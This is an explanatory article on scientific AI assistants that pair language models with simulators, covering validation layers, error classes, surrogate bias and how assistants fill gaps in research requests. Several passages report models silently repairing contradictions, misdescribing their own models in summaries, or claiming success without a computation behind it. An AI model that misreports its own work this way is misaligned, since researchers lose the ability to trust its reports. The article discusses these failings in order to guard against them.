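# Scientific AI assistants built from language models, simulators and validation layers: how they work and how to keep them safe

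## What the parts are and what each one does

A scientific AI assistant is software that helps a researcher with part of their scientific work while the researcher stays in charge. One kind turns a research question in ordinary language into runs of a *simulator*, then checks and reports the results. A simulator is a program that computes from stated inputs how a modelled physical, chemical or biological system behaves, such as how gas spreads through porous rock or how lithium ions move through the liquid in a battery. Scientists have used simulators for decades, but using a language model to write much of the simulator's input from the researcher's question is new.

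King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes several classes of system that people often confuse. An "AI scientific assistant" works under close human direction, while an "agentic scientific system" plans and carries out a multi-step computation. Self-driving laboratories go further and choose and run physical experiments, and "AI Scientists" also form and revise hypotheses. Simulation assistants fall between the first two classes because they may run unattended for many steps, but a person poses the question and has to judge the answer. Most of the evidence about simulation assistants comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026, each covering a single system and often using tests that its developers designed, so one system's success rate may not apply to another.

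### Why combine a language model with a simulator

A language model can work from a loosely worded request, which a conventional simulator cannot do. For example, a geologist may write "stop injecting after four years and see whether the gas stays put", and the model can turn that into a stopping time and a list of quantities to save.

A language model's guess should not replace the simulator's calculation. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reviews earlier tests of language models in physical settings and concludes that strong verbal reasoning does not translate into robust physical prediction. The size of the calculation is also a problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system at Stanford that prepares runs for GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground fluid flow and rock deformation. One test case divides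 a faulted reservoir into 22,280 cells and solves for flow, deformation and friction together over 45 simulated days.

Developers therefore leave calculations to the simulator. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), an assistant for studies of electricity distribution, the established simulator OpenDSS does all the numerical computation. The language model can access it only through 36 defined tools, not by running its own code.

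A simulator has the opposite weakness, because it computes from any well-formed input, even the wrong one. If the user wanted 2 kg of gas per second and the input file has 20, the simulator will correctly compute what happens at 20. Some simulators do reject many runs. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called JutulGPT around a reservoir simulator that finishes a run only if mass-conservation errors are below set tolerances and the solver has converged. They treat the simulator as the arbiter of physical validity, but point out that a description in words always leaves choices open, and that different choices give models that are all physically valid but scientifically different. A finished run is therefore evidence about the physics of the input model, but not evidence that the user meant that model.

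### The four layers

The software around the simulator has four jobs, and it helps to think of each as a layer.

The *interaction layer* takes the user's request, asks for clarification and reports results. In *Masgent* (2025), an assistant for materials simulation, this layer is a chat where the user can refine a request over several turns and learn what information is still missing.

The *orchestration layer* splits the work into steps, assigns them, tracks their state and decides what happens next. It often relies on *agents*, which are language models that choose actions, such as calling a tool or writing a file, and see the results. Developers give these models very different amounts of freedom. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, in which a language model creates subtasks as it goes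 and passes each one to an agent that operates a single software package. In the Stanford system, fixed rules pick the next stage, and the language model inside the orchestrator only writes a running commentary. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that falls between these two. Its planning agents may delegate work, but only a separate class of helper agents may use tools.

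The *data layer* holds the documents, inputs, outputs, memory and records that the other parts read and write. *Dr. Claw* (2026), a workspace for research projects, has four stores: the tasks and their dependencies, the files, a log of decisions and a trace of what ran. Records like these supply *provenance*, the account of where each value, file and claim came from and what happened to it.

The *validation layer* is the set of checks that decide whether to accept a step or a result. Some are *deterministic checks*, tests in ordinary code that always give the same verdict for the same input. Others come from a *critic*, a language model that reviews another model's work and can pass it, return it or stop it. Some decisions may go to a person, and pausing the workflow to hand one over is called *escalation*. A check that must succeed before work can continue is a *gate*. *CyberNeuro* (2026),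 a system for analysing brain images and clinical data, gives a clear reason for having a validation layer. Without one, a language model's statement that a computation succeeded might be taken as evidence that the computation took place.

These names describe functions, and published systems divide the same work differently. The longest list of parts here comes from *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for linking whole research facilities.

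| System | Its own division | Where its checks sit |
|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Claw* | Interaction, orchestration, execution | A "verify" step in each work cycle, plus human checkpoints |
| *Grid-Orch* | User interface, language-model layer, tool server, simulation engine | The tool server, which checks the form of each call |
| *Masgent* | Chat interface, menu-driven command line, core utilities | Before any operation that the chat requests |
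| JutulGPT (Lie and colleagues) | Conversational, tool and runtime layers | Code analysis before the run, then the simulator's own tolerances |
| Paimon (Park and colleagues) | Expert knowledge, orchestrator, executors | A committee of critics that reviews each subtask |
| AISAC (Bhattacharya and Som) | Core execution, project adaptation, knowledge management, persistence and provenance, inference endpoints | Rules in the core on which agent may use which tool |
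| *CyberNeuro* | Planning, validation, dispatch, reporting | A stage of its own, with further checks after execution |
| Oak Ridge blueprint (Shin and colleagues) | Human interface, intelligence service, workflow orchestration, coordination and communication, resource and data management, infrastructure abstraction | Spread out; people validate hypotheses at the interface |

Only *CyberNeuro* lists validation among its main parts. The others spread it across their parts, so a diagram of a system's layers is little help in judging which errors the system can catch.

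### One request from start to finish

Taverniers and colleagues gave their system a request about carbon dioxide storage: inject carbon dioxide underground at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, then monitor without injection until day 3,650. Early versions of the system got both the rate and the stopping time wrong. Most of the detail here about how a system should handle the request comes from their design.

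The interaction layer turns the sentence into a short list of parameters: the substance, the rate, a start at day 0, a stop at day 1,460 and an end at day 3,650. The sentence doesn't include the depth, the kind of rock, the temperature and much else. A fuller description may include these. Otherwise, the system has to prompt the user for them, or apply a default and log it. In the Stanford system, each log entry contains the component, the field, the value and the reason, but the log doesn't include values that the language model filled in by itself.

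The orchestration layer turns the parameters into an ordered set of jobs: find documentation and similar examples, build the mesh of cells, write the input file, run GEOS, and extract the results. The input file is easy to get wrong. It is a structured text file whose rules allow roughly 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, and the rules change between GEOS releases. The language model writes the parts of the file for which the developers have no construction rule. Ordinary code builds the rest, including the injection, which must start at 2 kg/s and stop after 1,460 days, or 126,144,000 seconds.

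Every stage reads from and writes to the data layer. By the time GEOS starts, that layer holds the request, the input file, the mesh and the status of each stage. Afterwards it also holds the simulator's logs, the saved results and the check reports. Anyone who later wants to rerun the simulation or find out why it went wrong needs all of this.

The validation layer first acts before the run, when it receives the input file and the user's request. It checks whether the file has a legal structure, whether its values are physically possible, and whether it matches the request. The last check, called a *fidelity check*, here compares the substance, rate, units and injection period in the file with those in the request. If they agree, GEOS runs, ending one of its time steps exactly when injection stops so that it can save the stored mass at that moment.

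Then the validation layer acts on the result. The user's own numbers fix what the result must show:

2 kg/s × 1,460 days × 86,400 s/day = 252,288,000 kg

The stored carbon dioxide must have increased by that amount when injection stops, provided that none can leave the modelled volume. Taverniers and colleagues require agreement within 1%. They also require that, at every saved time during monitoring, the stored mass differs from its value at shutoff by no more than 1% of the requested injection. This second condition matters because a check of the final mass alone would accept a run that injected only 0.8 kg/s but never stopped, since it would hold exactly 252,288,000 kg on day 3,650.

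In five complete runs of the request, the largest mismatch at shutoff was about six parts in ten million, or 160 kg, and the median run took under two and a half minutes from description to verdict. The developers had written the construction rule and the checks in response to failures on this same problem, so the runs show that the path works but not how often an unfamiliar request would succeed.

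Last, the interaction layer reports the accepted result, ideally with the defaults used to produce it. The researcher still has to judge whether a closed block of rock with this injection schedule is a sensible model of any real site.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort the mistakes of such systems by their effect on the result and whether anyone would notice them. Their example comes from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in tiny time steps. Suppose the user asked for steps of 2 femtoseconds (fs), where 1 fs is a millionth of a billionth of a second.

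If the system uses a 1 fs timestep, the run needs twice as many steps to cover the same period, but the physics stays sound. This is a *benign* error. If it uses 3 fs, the run finishes and produces plausible data, but the thermodynamics are wrong. This is a *silent* error. At 10 fs the simulation crashes immediately, which is a *loud* error. Longer steps cause these problems because the fastest vibrations in many molecules, those of bonds to hydrogen, repeat about every 10 fs, and long steps follow them badly or not at all. An error is also loud if the run finishes with an obviously impossible result, as when the system sets 3,000 K instead of the requested 300 K.

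The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, since the same mistake in the example changes class with its size. The classes also describe an error's consequences, not whether the run followed instructions. A strict fidelity check would reject all three runs because none of them used 2 fs. Deciding which rejections matter takes knowledge of the physics, and Park and colleagues had human experts assign the severity of each error.

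Silent errors matter most because nothing in the normal workflow stops them. A loud error wastes computing time, but it leaves a message, so the orchestration layer can pass the log to a language model, get a correction and run the job again. After a silent error, the run ends normally and no repair begins, so the wrong result can end up in a paper or in a regulator's assessment of a storage site. One good run doesn't guarantee another, since the same prompt to Paimon can lead to a flawless simulation one time and a silent failure the next.

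Park and colleagues go further and argue that silent errors leave no signal in the output, so only inspecting the simulation script can catch them. This is too strong for the carbon dioxide request, because anyone can calculate the right mass beforehand and compare it with the output. It is much closer to true for the quantities researchers actually want from a simulator, since they are unlikely to run one for an answer they already have. Much of the validation layer's value comes from making silent errors visible.

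### Early history

In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) connected a language model to a physics simulator. When they asked GPT-3 which of two baseballs falls faster, it wrongly chose the heavier one. They then had a second, smaller language model translate the question into a scene for MuJoCo, a physics engine. MuJoCo ran the scene, and a program added the outcome to GPT-3's prompt as a hint. The abstract reports that accuracy on 39 types of textbook problem rose on average by 27.9 percentage points without worked examples and by 46.0 with them, while the body of the paper gives 18.4 and 34.2, averaged over all model sizes. A physics engine had also generated the benchmark's correct answers, so the gain shows mainly that a language model can relay what a simulator computes. The translation was also easy by later standards, because the smaller model had been trained on 200,000 pairs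 of question and code from templates of the same problem types.

In 2023 two groups connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools. Coscientist, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), had a planner with four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and carry out an experiment. In one test the planner caused an obvious error by using the wrong name for a laboratory robot's command. It corrected the name after consulting the documentation, and the robot then made the intended products of two standard reactions. ChemCrow, described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools and synthesised an insect repellent and three catalysts on a robotic platform. It had a rule that stopped work on controlled chemicals. Bran and colleagues added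 the tools partly because GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12345 by 98765. They also warned that any tool is useless if flawed reasoning leads the model to give it "garbage inputs".

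## Choosing a simulator and knowing where it stops being reliable

Someone has to choose the program that will compute the answer before an assistant can write any input. In the carbon dioxide example, the developers had already chosen GEOS. An assistant with several programs available has to choose for itself, and its options may be of three kinds. An established numerical *solver* works through the governing equations, on a mesh or atom by atom. A *surrogate* is a fast approximate model, usually machine-learned, that stands in for a slower simulator. Some systems also use a third kind, a language model asked to predict what a simulation would return.

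| | Numerical solver | Surrogate | Language-model stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more run | Seconds to weeks, rising steeply with detail | Often seconds, after expensive training | One call to the model |
| Basis of its accuracy | The equations, their constants and the mesh | The training data, often solver output | Similar cases in the prompt or in training |
| Typical failure | A correct calculation of the wrong physics | Plausible output far from the training data | A fluent guess with no calculation behind it |
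| Warning of failure | Often a crash or an unconverged result | None unless the developers add one | None unless the developers add one |

### Solver, surrogate or language model

Solvers have the best-understood errors, and the main objection to them is the amount of computation they need. Du's essay on AI for science, *The Scientist and the Simulator*, gives rough limits on how many atoms each method can handle. Computers can solve the equations of quantum physics for tens of atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the electrons as a cloud, can handle hundreds. Force fields, which replace the electrons with simple forces between atoms, can handle millions. Each step up in size leaves out some physics. For example, most force fields cannot represent a breaking chemical bond, so if an assistant uses one to study a reaction, the simulation will finish but its result will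 be worthless.

Finer detail also takes more computation. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes a solver for heat flow along a line and measures its computation as the number of mesh points times the number of time steps. The time step has to shrink with the square of the spacing between points. Doubling the number of points therefore quadruples the number of steps, and the run takes 2 × 4 = 8 times as much computation. A coarser mesh takes less computation but adds numerical error, which ordinary code can often detect.

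Most of the computation for a surrogate goes into training it, before anyone uses it. GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while the traditional method takes hours on a supercomputer. Du points out that GraphCast learned from the output of fifty years of physics-based weather modelling. A surrogate trained this way can inherit the older model's errors, and it adds its own.

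A surrogate takes little enough compute that agents can query it hundreds of times. In *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces Using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations*, Vishwasrao, Giral and colleagues (2026) trained one to generate the flow past two cylinders, one behind the other. They had solver data for 28 spacings between 3.5 and 10 cylinder diameters, and used 14 for training and the rest for validation and testing. Their agents then evaluated about 1,600 combinations of spacing and position in the gap. The wake's momentum deficit peaked about 1.2 diameters in front of the rear cylinder's centre, whatever the spacing. The point where the wake blocks the flow least jumped downstream once the spacing passed roughly 7 diameters. Solver results closely matched the surrogate on the jump but differed slightly on the momentum peak at some spacings. These comparisons test how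 well the surrogate reproduces the solver's results, but not how well it predicts the flow of real water or air.

*SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) uses a language model to predict the result of a step instead of running it. The system plans maintenance work on industrial equipment such as chillers, where each step normally requires calls to sensors and databases. Its SimulatorAgent searches a database for similar tasks that succeeded before, then prompts a language model with their summaries to predict the text that the real step would return. A critic reads the prediction and decides whether the plan can stop there.

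On 261 test scenarios, SPIN cut the average number of tool calls per run from 11.81 to 6.82 and raised the share of tasks accomplished from 0.638 to 0.706. The SimulatorAgent's predictions probably contributed little to the reduction in calls, because a version without the SimulatorAgent averaged 6.94, though on a smaller set of scenarios. The predictions may have made early stopping safer. On the 95 scenarios that all versions shared, 25% of runs ended too early both in the original system and with the SimulatorAgent, compared with 38% in the version without it.

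In the one prediction Ozaki and Patel print, the model correctly lists the six assets at a site. Old records can contain such a list, but not the result of a physical simulation that nobody has run. The SimulatorAgent also gives no estimate of its uncertainty, and its developers warn that it can be inaccurate when past logs are sparse or conditions have changed. A scientific assistant could reasonably use such a stand-in to help decide which run to do next, but it should not report the predictions as results.

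### The domain of validity

A simulator's *domain of validity* is the range of conditions over which someone has compared it with measurements and found the agreement good enough for the purpose. It is easy to confuse this with the range of inputs the program accepts or the range of a surrogate's training data.

A spacing of 5 diameters is well inside the cylinder surrogate's training range, but all of the training data describe two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of 500 (the Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity). In experiments, the wake of a single cylinder becomes three-dimensional at a Reynolds number of about 190, so the solver that produced the data leaves out part of the real flow at every spacing. Vishwasrao and colleagues note that the change near 7 diameters roughly matches flow regimes known from experiments, which is some reassurance about the pattern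 but not about the exact numbers.

The simplest way to keep an assistant inside the domain is to store the limits with the simulator and have ordinary code check every request against them before a run. The code can refuse a request outside the limits or pass it to a slower solver that covers the case. It can run a request near the edge and attach a warning. Vishwasrao and colleagues write the allowed spacings into their planning agent's prompt. This is weaker because a language model can fail to follow its prompt, while a check inside the tool that runs the surrogate would apply regardless of what the planner wrote.

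The limits also have to cover conditions that the simulator doesn't take as input. The cylinder surrogate takes only a spacing. If a user asks about a spacing of 5 diameters at a Reynolds number of 5,000, the spacing passes the check and the surrogate returns the flow at a Reynolds number of 500. To prevent this, the assistant has to compare the whole request with the conditions the surrogate was built for before reducing it to a spacing.

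Checking the output can catch some further failures. The surrogate generates a picture of the whole flow, including the cylinders, so code can measure the rear cylinder's position. If the cylinder is too far from where it was requested, the system marks the run as unreliable, excludes it and tries another spacing nearby. This catches badly broken pictures, but a picture with both cylinders in the right place can still have the wrong velocities.

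### Letting a simulator settle single claims

A long scientific answer usually mixes claims that a given simulator can settle with claims that it cannot. Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *SimulRAG*, built a system that separates them. Its name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up material and adds it to a language model's prompt. Here the material comes from simulator runs. The system works in five steps:

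1. The language model answers the question five times without the simulator. It splits the answers into single claims, such as "the city warms by about 0.3°C by 2040", and merges duplicates.
2. A program estimates how uncertain each claim is from how well the five answers support it.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the simulator's handbook and judges whether the simulator can settle each claim.
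4. The language model turns the question into parameter settings. The simulator runs with them, and a template turns the output into text.
5. The language model compares this text with each claim that is both uncertain and within the simulator's reach. It keeps claims that agree, rewrites claims that conflict and leaves undecided ones as they were. The system then drops claims that still have low confidence and joins the rest into an answer.

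For the second step, the program draws a graph with a node for every answer and every claim, and a line wherever an answer supports a claim. If the graph is all in one piece, the confidence in claim *c* is

conf(*c*) = (*N* − 1) / (sum of the distances from *c* to every other node)

where *N* is the number of nodes and a distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. Suppose that all five answers support claim A and only one supports claim B, so *N* is 7. From A, the five answers are at distance 1 and B is at distance 2, which gives 6/7, or 0.86. From B, its one supporting answer is at distance 1, A is at distance 2 and the other four answers are at distance 3. That gives 6/15, or 0.40. With a threshold between the two, B goes to the simulator and A does not.

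This score measures agreement, and a language model can make the same mistake five times. The mistaken claim then gets a high confidence score and is not checked, so the error stays in the answer unnoticed.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions about climate, 1,000 about influenza and 200 about city traffic, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with two simpler methods. One gave the language model the simulator's output before it answered, and the other provided the output afterwards so that the model could revise its whole answer. A language-model judge marked the claims that concerned the simulator, and PhD students marked the rest. On a sample of 30 questions per subject, experts agreed with the judge 95.8% of the time.

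SimulRAG's answers contained on average 30.4% more distinct true claims than those of the best simpler method, and a 16.3% higher proportion of their claims were true. The handbook judge excluded 34.5% of climate claims, 41% of influenza claims and 50.4% of traffic claims from checking, and human reviewers confirmed that the simulator could not check most of them. Selectively checking 45% of the claims raised F1, a score that penalises both keeping false claims and losing true ones, by 14.1 points over no checking, while checking the other 55% added only 2.2 points.

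The scores do not show how close the answers came to reality, because a language model wrote the reference answers from the output of the climate and influenza simulators, which are themselves surrogates. SimulRAG consults the same surrogates when it revises. If the climate surrogate is wrong about a city, the reference answer is wrong in the same way, and a correct claim counts as a mistake. A handbook explains what a simulator can compute, but the handbook judge can apply a domain of validity only if somebody has written one into the handbook. Xu and colleagues also assume that every question relates to an available simulator. A real assistant cannot assume this.

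### How a search picks out a surrogate's errors

Cheap surrogates make large searches possible, and a large search tends to select candidates whose errors happen to be flattering. Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 candidate materials by an energy in electronvolts (eV), where higher is better. In truth they are all equally good, with the value μ. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, so candidate *i* gets the score

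*s*ᵢ = μ + 0.1 *Z*ᵢ

where *Z*ᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The top candidate scores μ + 0.1 *M*, where *M* is the largest of the 1,000 draws. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that one draw lies below *z*, then all of them do with probability Φ(*z*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Differentiating this gives the density of *M*, and so its mean:

E[*M*] = ∫ *z* · 1000 φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)⁹⁹⁹ d*z* ≈ 3.24

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all values of *z*. The top candidate therefore looks about 0.1 × 3.24 ≈ 0.32 eV better than it is. As a rough check, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, so the largest of 1,000 should be near that value.

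An error of 0.32 eV is large in chemistry. In a reaction's energy barrier, it changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about 300,000. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates searched, from 0.15 eV for 10 to 0.49 eV for a million.

Real candidates differ in quality, which helps. If their true values also vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, the top score is on average 0.46 eV above the mean, and half of that difference is real. But real errors are rarely this regular. Surrogates tend to be least accurate on candidates unlike their training data, and a search for extreme scores often selects such candidates.

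The usual remedy is to rerun the top candidates in a better model. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, used DFT as the reference for its candidates, according to Du. In the example, rerunning the top 20 would show that they are all ordinary, if the better model's errors are unrelated to the surrogate's. Picking the best of the 20 by the new scores reintroduces a small bias, about 0.02 × 1.87 ≈ 0.04 eV if the better model has a standard error of 0.02 eV.

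Rerunning the surrogate's top candidates in the full simulator does not recover good candidates that the surrogate scored too low, because those are never rerun. It also misses any error that the two models share. A surrogate trained on DFT output inherits DFT's errors, so a DFT rerun will tend to reproduce them. Finding those errors requires measurements or a model with different approximations.

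### When a conventional scan beats a language model

An assistant that has chosen a solver still has to set numerical parameters, such as the number of mesh points. Experts do this partly by intuition. Cao and colleagues compared five language models with a conventional scan on 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. For most parameters, the scan is ordinary code that starts with a coarse value and refines it by a fixed factor until two successive runs agree closely enough. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, so that the measure would not depend on the computer.

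Given one guess, the models met the accuracy requirement in 45–62% of 2,643 tasks, and in only 34–50% at the strictest level. Their successful guesses used about two to six times as much computation as the least computationally demanding adequate setting the scan found. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, they succeeded in 66–81% of 2,304 tasks, but used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the entire scan.

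The test favours the scan because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that the scan could solve. It also favours the language models, because the average cost covers only their successes. Cao and colleagues report that including the cost of failures did not change their conclusions.

The models came closest to the scan when the user needed little accuracy. At that accuracy, they used slightly less computation than the scan for unusual, solver-specific parameters, such as the one that limits false ripples around a shock wave. They also used less than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each trial from a statistical model of the earlier ones. More reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5's results. Examples from past runs improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single guesses but worsened its results over several attempts, apparently because it stayed near the values in the examples.

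Cao and colleagues recommend that the language model call the scan instead of searching by itself. The model probably shouldn't choose the starting point either. When language models supplied the first value for a search algorithm, success rose by 8.6%, but the computation required doubled because the models chose cautious settings that were finer than necessary.

These results cover one parameter at a time. A full scan of three parameters with 20 values each needs 20³ = 8,000 runs, which is too many for a slow solver, so a language model's judgement might be more useful there. The language models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may guess better.

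### Controlled experiments inside a simulation

Researchers often want to know what would happen if they changed something, which takes at least two simulation runs. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making these comparisons, built with the drug company AstraZeneca. The system helps engineers plan crystallisation, the step in which a drug comes out of solution as solid crystals.

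The system has six parts, five of them based on GPT-4o. The first turns the request into a list of requirements, and a planner decides where a simulation would help. An operator then writes the simulator calls, and an executor made of ordinary code runs them and returns any error message so that the operator can try again. An interpreter that can read images describes the resulting plots, and a reporter writes the answer. For each process parameter that seems relevant, the operator compares a baseline with a run in which only that parameter differs:

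(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₙ) → (*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + δ, …, *x*ₙ)

Since everything else is the same, any difference in the result comes from the change in *x*ᵢ, at least in the simulation.

In one task, the user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 µm. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to 3°C per hour, in line with the common rule that slow cooling gives larger crystals. The full system simulated both rates, found larger crystals at 5.25°C per hour, and recommended even faster cooling.

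The comparison makes the answer more specific, but there are two reasons for caution. The reported comparison covers only 3 and 5.25°C per hour, so the advice to go above 5.25 is an extrapolation, which one more run could have tested. The simulator also contains constants fitted to data, and Xia and colleagues do not state its domain of validity. A result that contradicts a common rule may be a real feature of this process or an error in the model, and more runs of the same model cannot show which.

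Two senior specialists rated the system on five tasks, giving it 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness. They scored the versions without a simulator below 3, which they regarded as unusable. The system's simulator calls were appropriate 94% of the time, but it made only 64% of the calls that the task needed. The simulation supported 76% of the system's hypotheses. Without the part that lists requirements, that share fell to 45% and only 65% of calls were appropriate. These figures are rough because they rest on just 17 simulation results for the full system and 30 for the version without that part. Support from the simulation also shows only that a hypothesis agrees with the model, not that it holds in a real crystalliser.

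Changing one factor at a time also misses effects that appear only when two factors change together. Suppose the outcome is the product *x*₁*x*₂ and both factors are 0 at the baseline. Raising either one alone to 1 leaves the outcome at 0, so the agents would report that neither factor matters, although raising both gives an outcome of 1. Running all four combinations would reveal the effect, but the number of runs doubles with each added factor.

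## Turning a research question into a simulation input

Once an assistant has a simulator, it has to write an input that gives a value for every quantity in the simulator's equations. Researchers rarely state them all. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, give an example from finite-element analysis, which divides a solid into small pieces and computes how each one deforms. They asked a language model to model a cube under uniaxial compression, and it returned 193 lines of code for the simulator Abaqus. The request did not state the cube's size or material, how far to compress it, or how to hold its base. The code specified a steel cube 10 mm wide, moved its top down by 0.5 mm, and fixed its bottom face in every direction.

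Each of these values is plausible by itself, but together they describe something that steel cannot do. Compressing a 10 mm cube by 0.5 mm is a strain of 5%. With the language model's stiffness value of 200,000 MPa, the stress is roughly 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 MPa, about 40 times the yield stress of ordinary structural steel. The material definition that Lei and colleagues print has only elastic constants, and a purely elastic solid never yields, so the run would probably finish with a smooth but meaningless result. The fixed bottom face also stops the cube from widening there, so the compression is not strictly uniaxial.

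### Asking, assuming or not noticing

An assistant can respond to a gap in the research question by asking the user, stating an assumption and carrying on, or showing no sign of noticing. Only the last leaves the user with no way of knowing that there was a choice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three responses to classify agents that write research reports.

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models find such gaps. It defines a complete task by nine entries: the objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, requested outputs and tool-specific settings. The researchers made 1,142 flawed requests by hand, either removing information from well-posed problems or adding contradictions to them. A model could ask one question per turn, for up to 11 turns,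 and a simulated user answered from the original problem, which the model couldn't see.

The best model resolved only 52.7% of the fluid-mechanics requests with missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1% of cases in a test of everyday ambiguity, but only 18.2% to 65.6% of scientific cases, depending on the field. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Somasekharan and colleagues dropped cases that every model solved easily. Models resolved contradictions more easily than omissions, but they often repaired a contradiction without mentioning it, which gives a correct specification that the user never agreed to.

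Lei and colleagues require a check for gaps before any modelling starts. An agent drafts a specification, compares it with a checklist, converts mixed units and asks for any missing information. For the cube, it raised seven points, including the edge length, the load and whether the bottom face should be free to widen. This example illustrates the check but does not measure how much it helps.

Too many questions at the start can overwhelm a user, who may not know all the answers yet. The gate therefore covers only what the planning agent needs to choose a modelling approach, and later agents ask about details such as the parameters of a material law. Lei and colleagues contrast this with MCP-SIM, an earlier assistant that infers every missing detail. Paimon, by Park and colleagues, lets users choose a setting that ranges from fully autonomous work to confirming the details of the method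 at each stage.

### How JutulGPT fills the gaps

JutulGPT, the reservoir assistant of Lie and colleagues, works in a loop. It interprets the request and looks for missing choices, retrieves documentation and examples, writes code, runs it, and uses any errors to revise the code. When it finds a missing choice, it either asks the user or makes an assumption and logs it. Retrieval mainly fills gaps in the assistant's knowledge of the simulator, such as how to define a well, because documentation can't show where this user wants one.

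In the largest test, a user asked for a dome-shaped oil reservoir of 300,000 cells in three layers, with four wells injecting water and three producing. The water injected over ten years had to equal the total volume of the pores. The user told the agent, JutulGPT, to consult them about important decisions. It asked about the porosity, the fluids' viscosities and densities, the starting conditions and details of the wells, and proposed a default for each, with a short reason. It suggested a constant porosity, as in typical examples for the simulator, but the user wanted it to vary randomly.

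Some gaps are a matter of calculation. The user gave each layer's permeability, a measure of how easily fluid flows through the rock, as a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and asked for a lognormal distribution. To sample one, a program needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm:

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²),  μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

JutulGPT converted the first layer's mean permeability of 100 millidarcies and standard deviation of 30 into the log-normal parameters μ ≈ 4.56 and σ ≈ 0.294. Using ln 100 ≈ 4.61 for μ instead would make the rock about 4% too permeable on average. The simulation would still conserve mass, so a mass-balance check would not catch the error.

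JutulGPT was less reliable in a simpler test, where the user wanted two runs contrasting favourable and unfavourable displacement of oil by water. Displacement is favourable when the water is less mobile than the oil, so, other things equal, the water should be more viscous. JutulGPT reversed this in its working notes but explained it correctly later. If the mistake had reached the code, both runs would have finished normally with their labels swapped.

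### Rebuilding a model from its description

Lie and colleagues then tested how much of the reservoir model could be recovered from a written description. They had JutulGPT write three texts about the finished model: detailed instructions for reproducing it in the same simulator, a formal technical report, and a short paragraph like those in journal articles. Three new agents each received one text and nothing else. Each agent produced a simulation that ran to completion but differed from the original.

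The detailed instructions gave the closest match. The grid, wells and injection schedule were the same, but the random permeabilities fell in different cells. Both scripts used the same random seed, but the new one drew the values cell by cell, while the original drew them layer by layer. This made little difference to the overall flow because the permeabilities of neighbouring cells were independent. In rock where permeable cells form connected channels, the same difference in placement could change which wells the water reaches.

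The technical report left out how the fluids' density depends on pressure. The original agent had never decided this, because its code used the simulator's default, which lets the fluids compress. The new agent noticed that the information was missing and made the fluids incompressible. Water and oil formed a mixed, patchy pattern in the original run, but in the new run the denser water sank quickly and spread along the permeable bottom layer.

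The agent with the journal-style paragraph also used incompressible fluids, because the paragraph described the densities as constant. JutulGPT had written that description when summarising its own model, even though the model was compressible. The agent also placed the producing wells symmetrically and used a different formula for the dome. The formula changed the dome's shape, which changed the pore volume and therefore the amount of water injected.

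With one attempt per text, the test can't show how often such differences occur. They also occur without language models. Lie and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 18 teams simulated the same carefully specified carbon dioxide storage problem. Unreported choices affected the results at least as much as reported ones. To repeat a simulation reliably, a researcher needs the code, all its parameters and the exact software versions as well as the description.

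### A fixed form for the request

Making the language model fill in a fixed form before anything runs can help expose gaps early. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a form, called ResearchIntent, for analysing human genetic data from the 1000 Genomes Project. The system analyses data rather than simulating physics, but it must also turn a loose question into exact settings. The form has fields for populations, chromosomes, genomic regions, and the type and focus of the analysis. In SimulRAG, Xu and colleagues similarly require the language model to return the simulator's parameters in a single structured object.

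Suppose a researcher wants to compare European and African populations in the HLA region, a group of immune genes. The language model fills in a form with the population codes EUR and AFR, positions 28,477,797 to 33,448,354 on chromosome 6, and the type of analysis, a comparison between populations. Ordinary code then turns the form into a workflow. The language model can misread the question, but it cannot add a step or change a setting once the form is complete.

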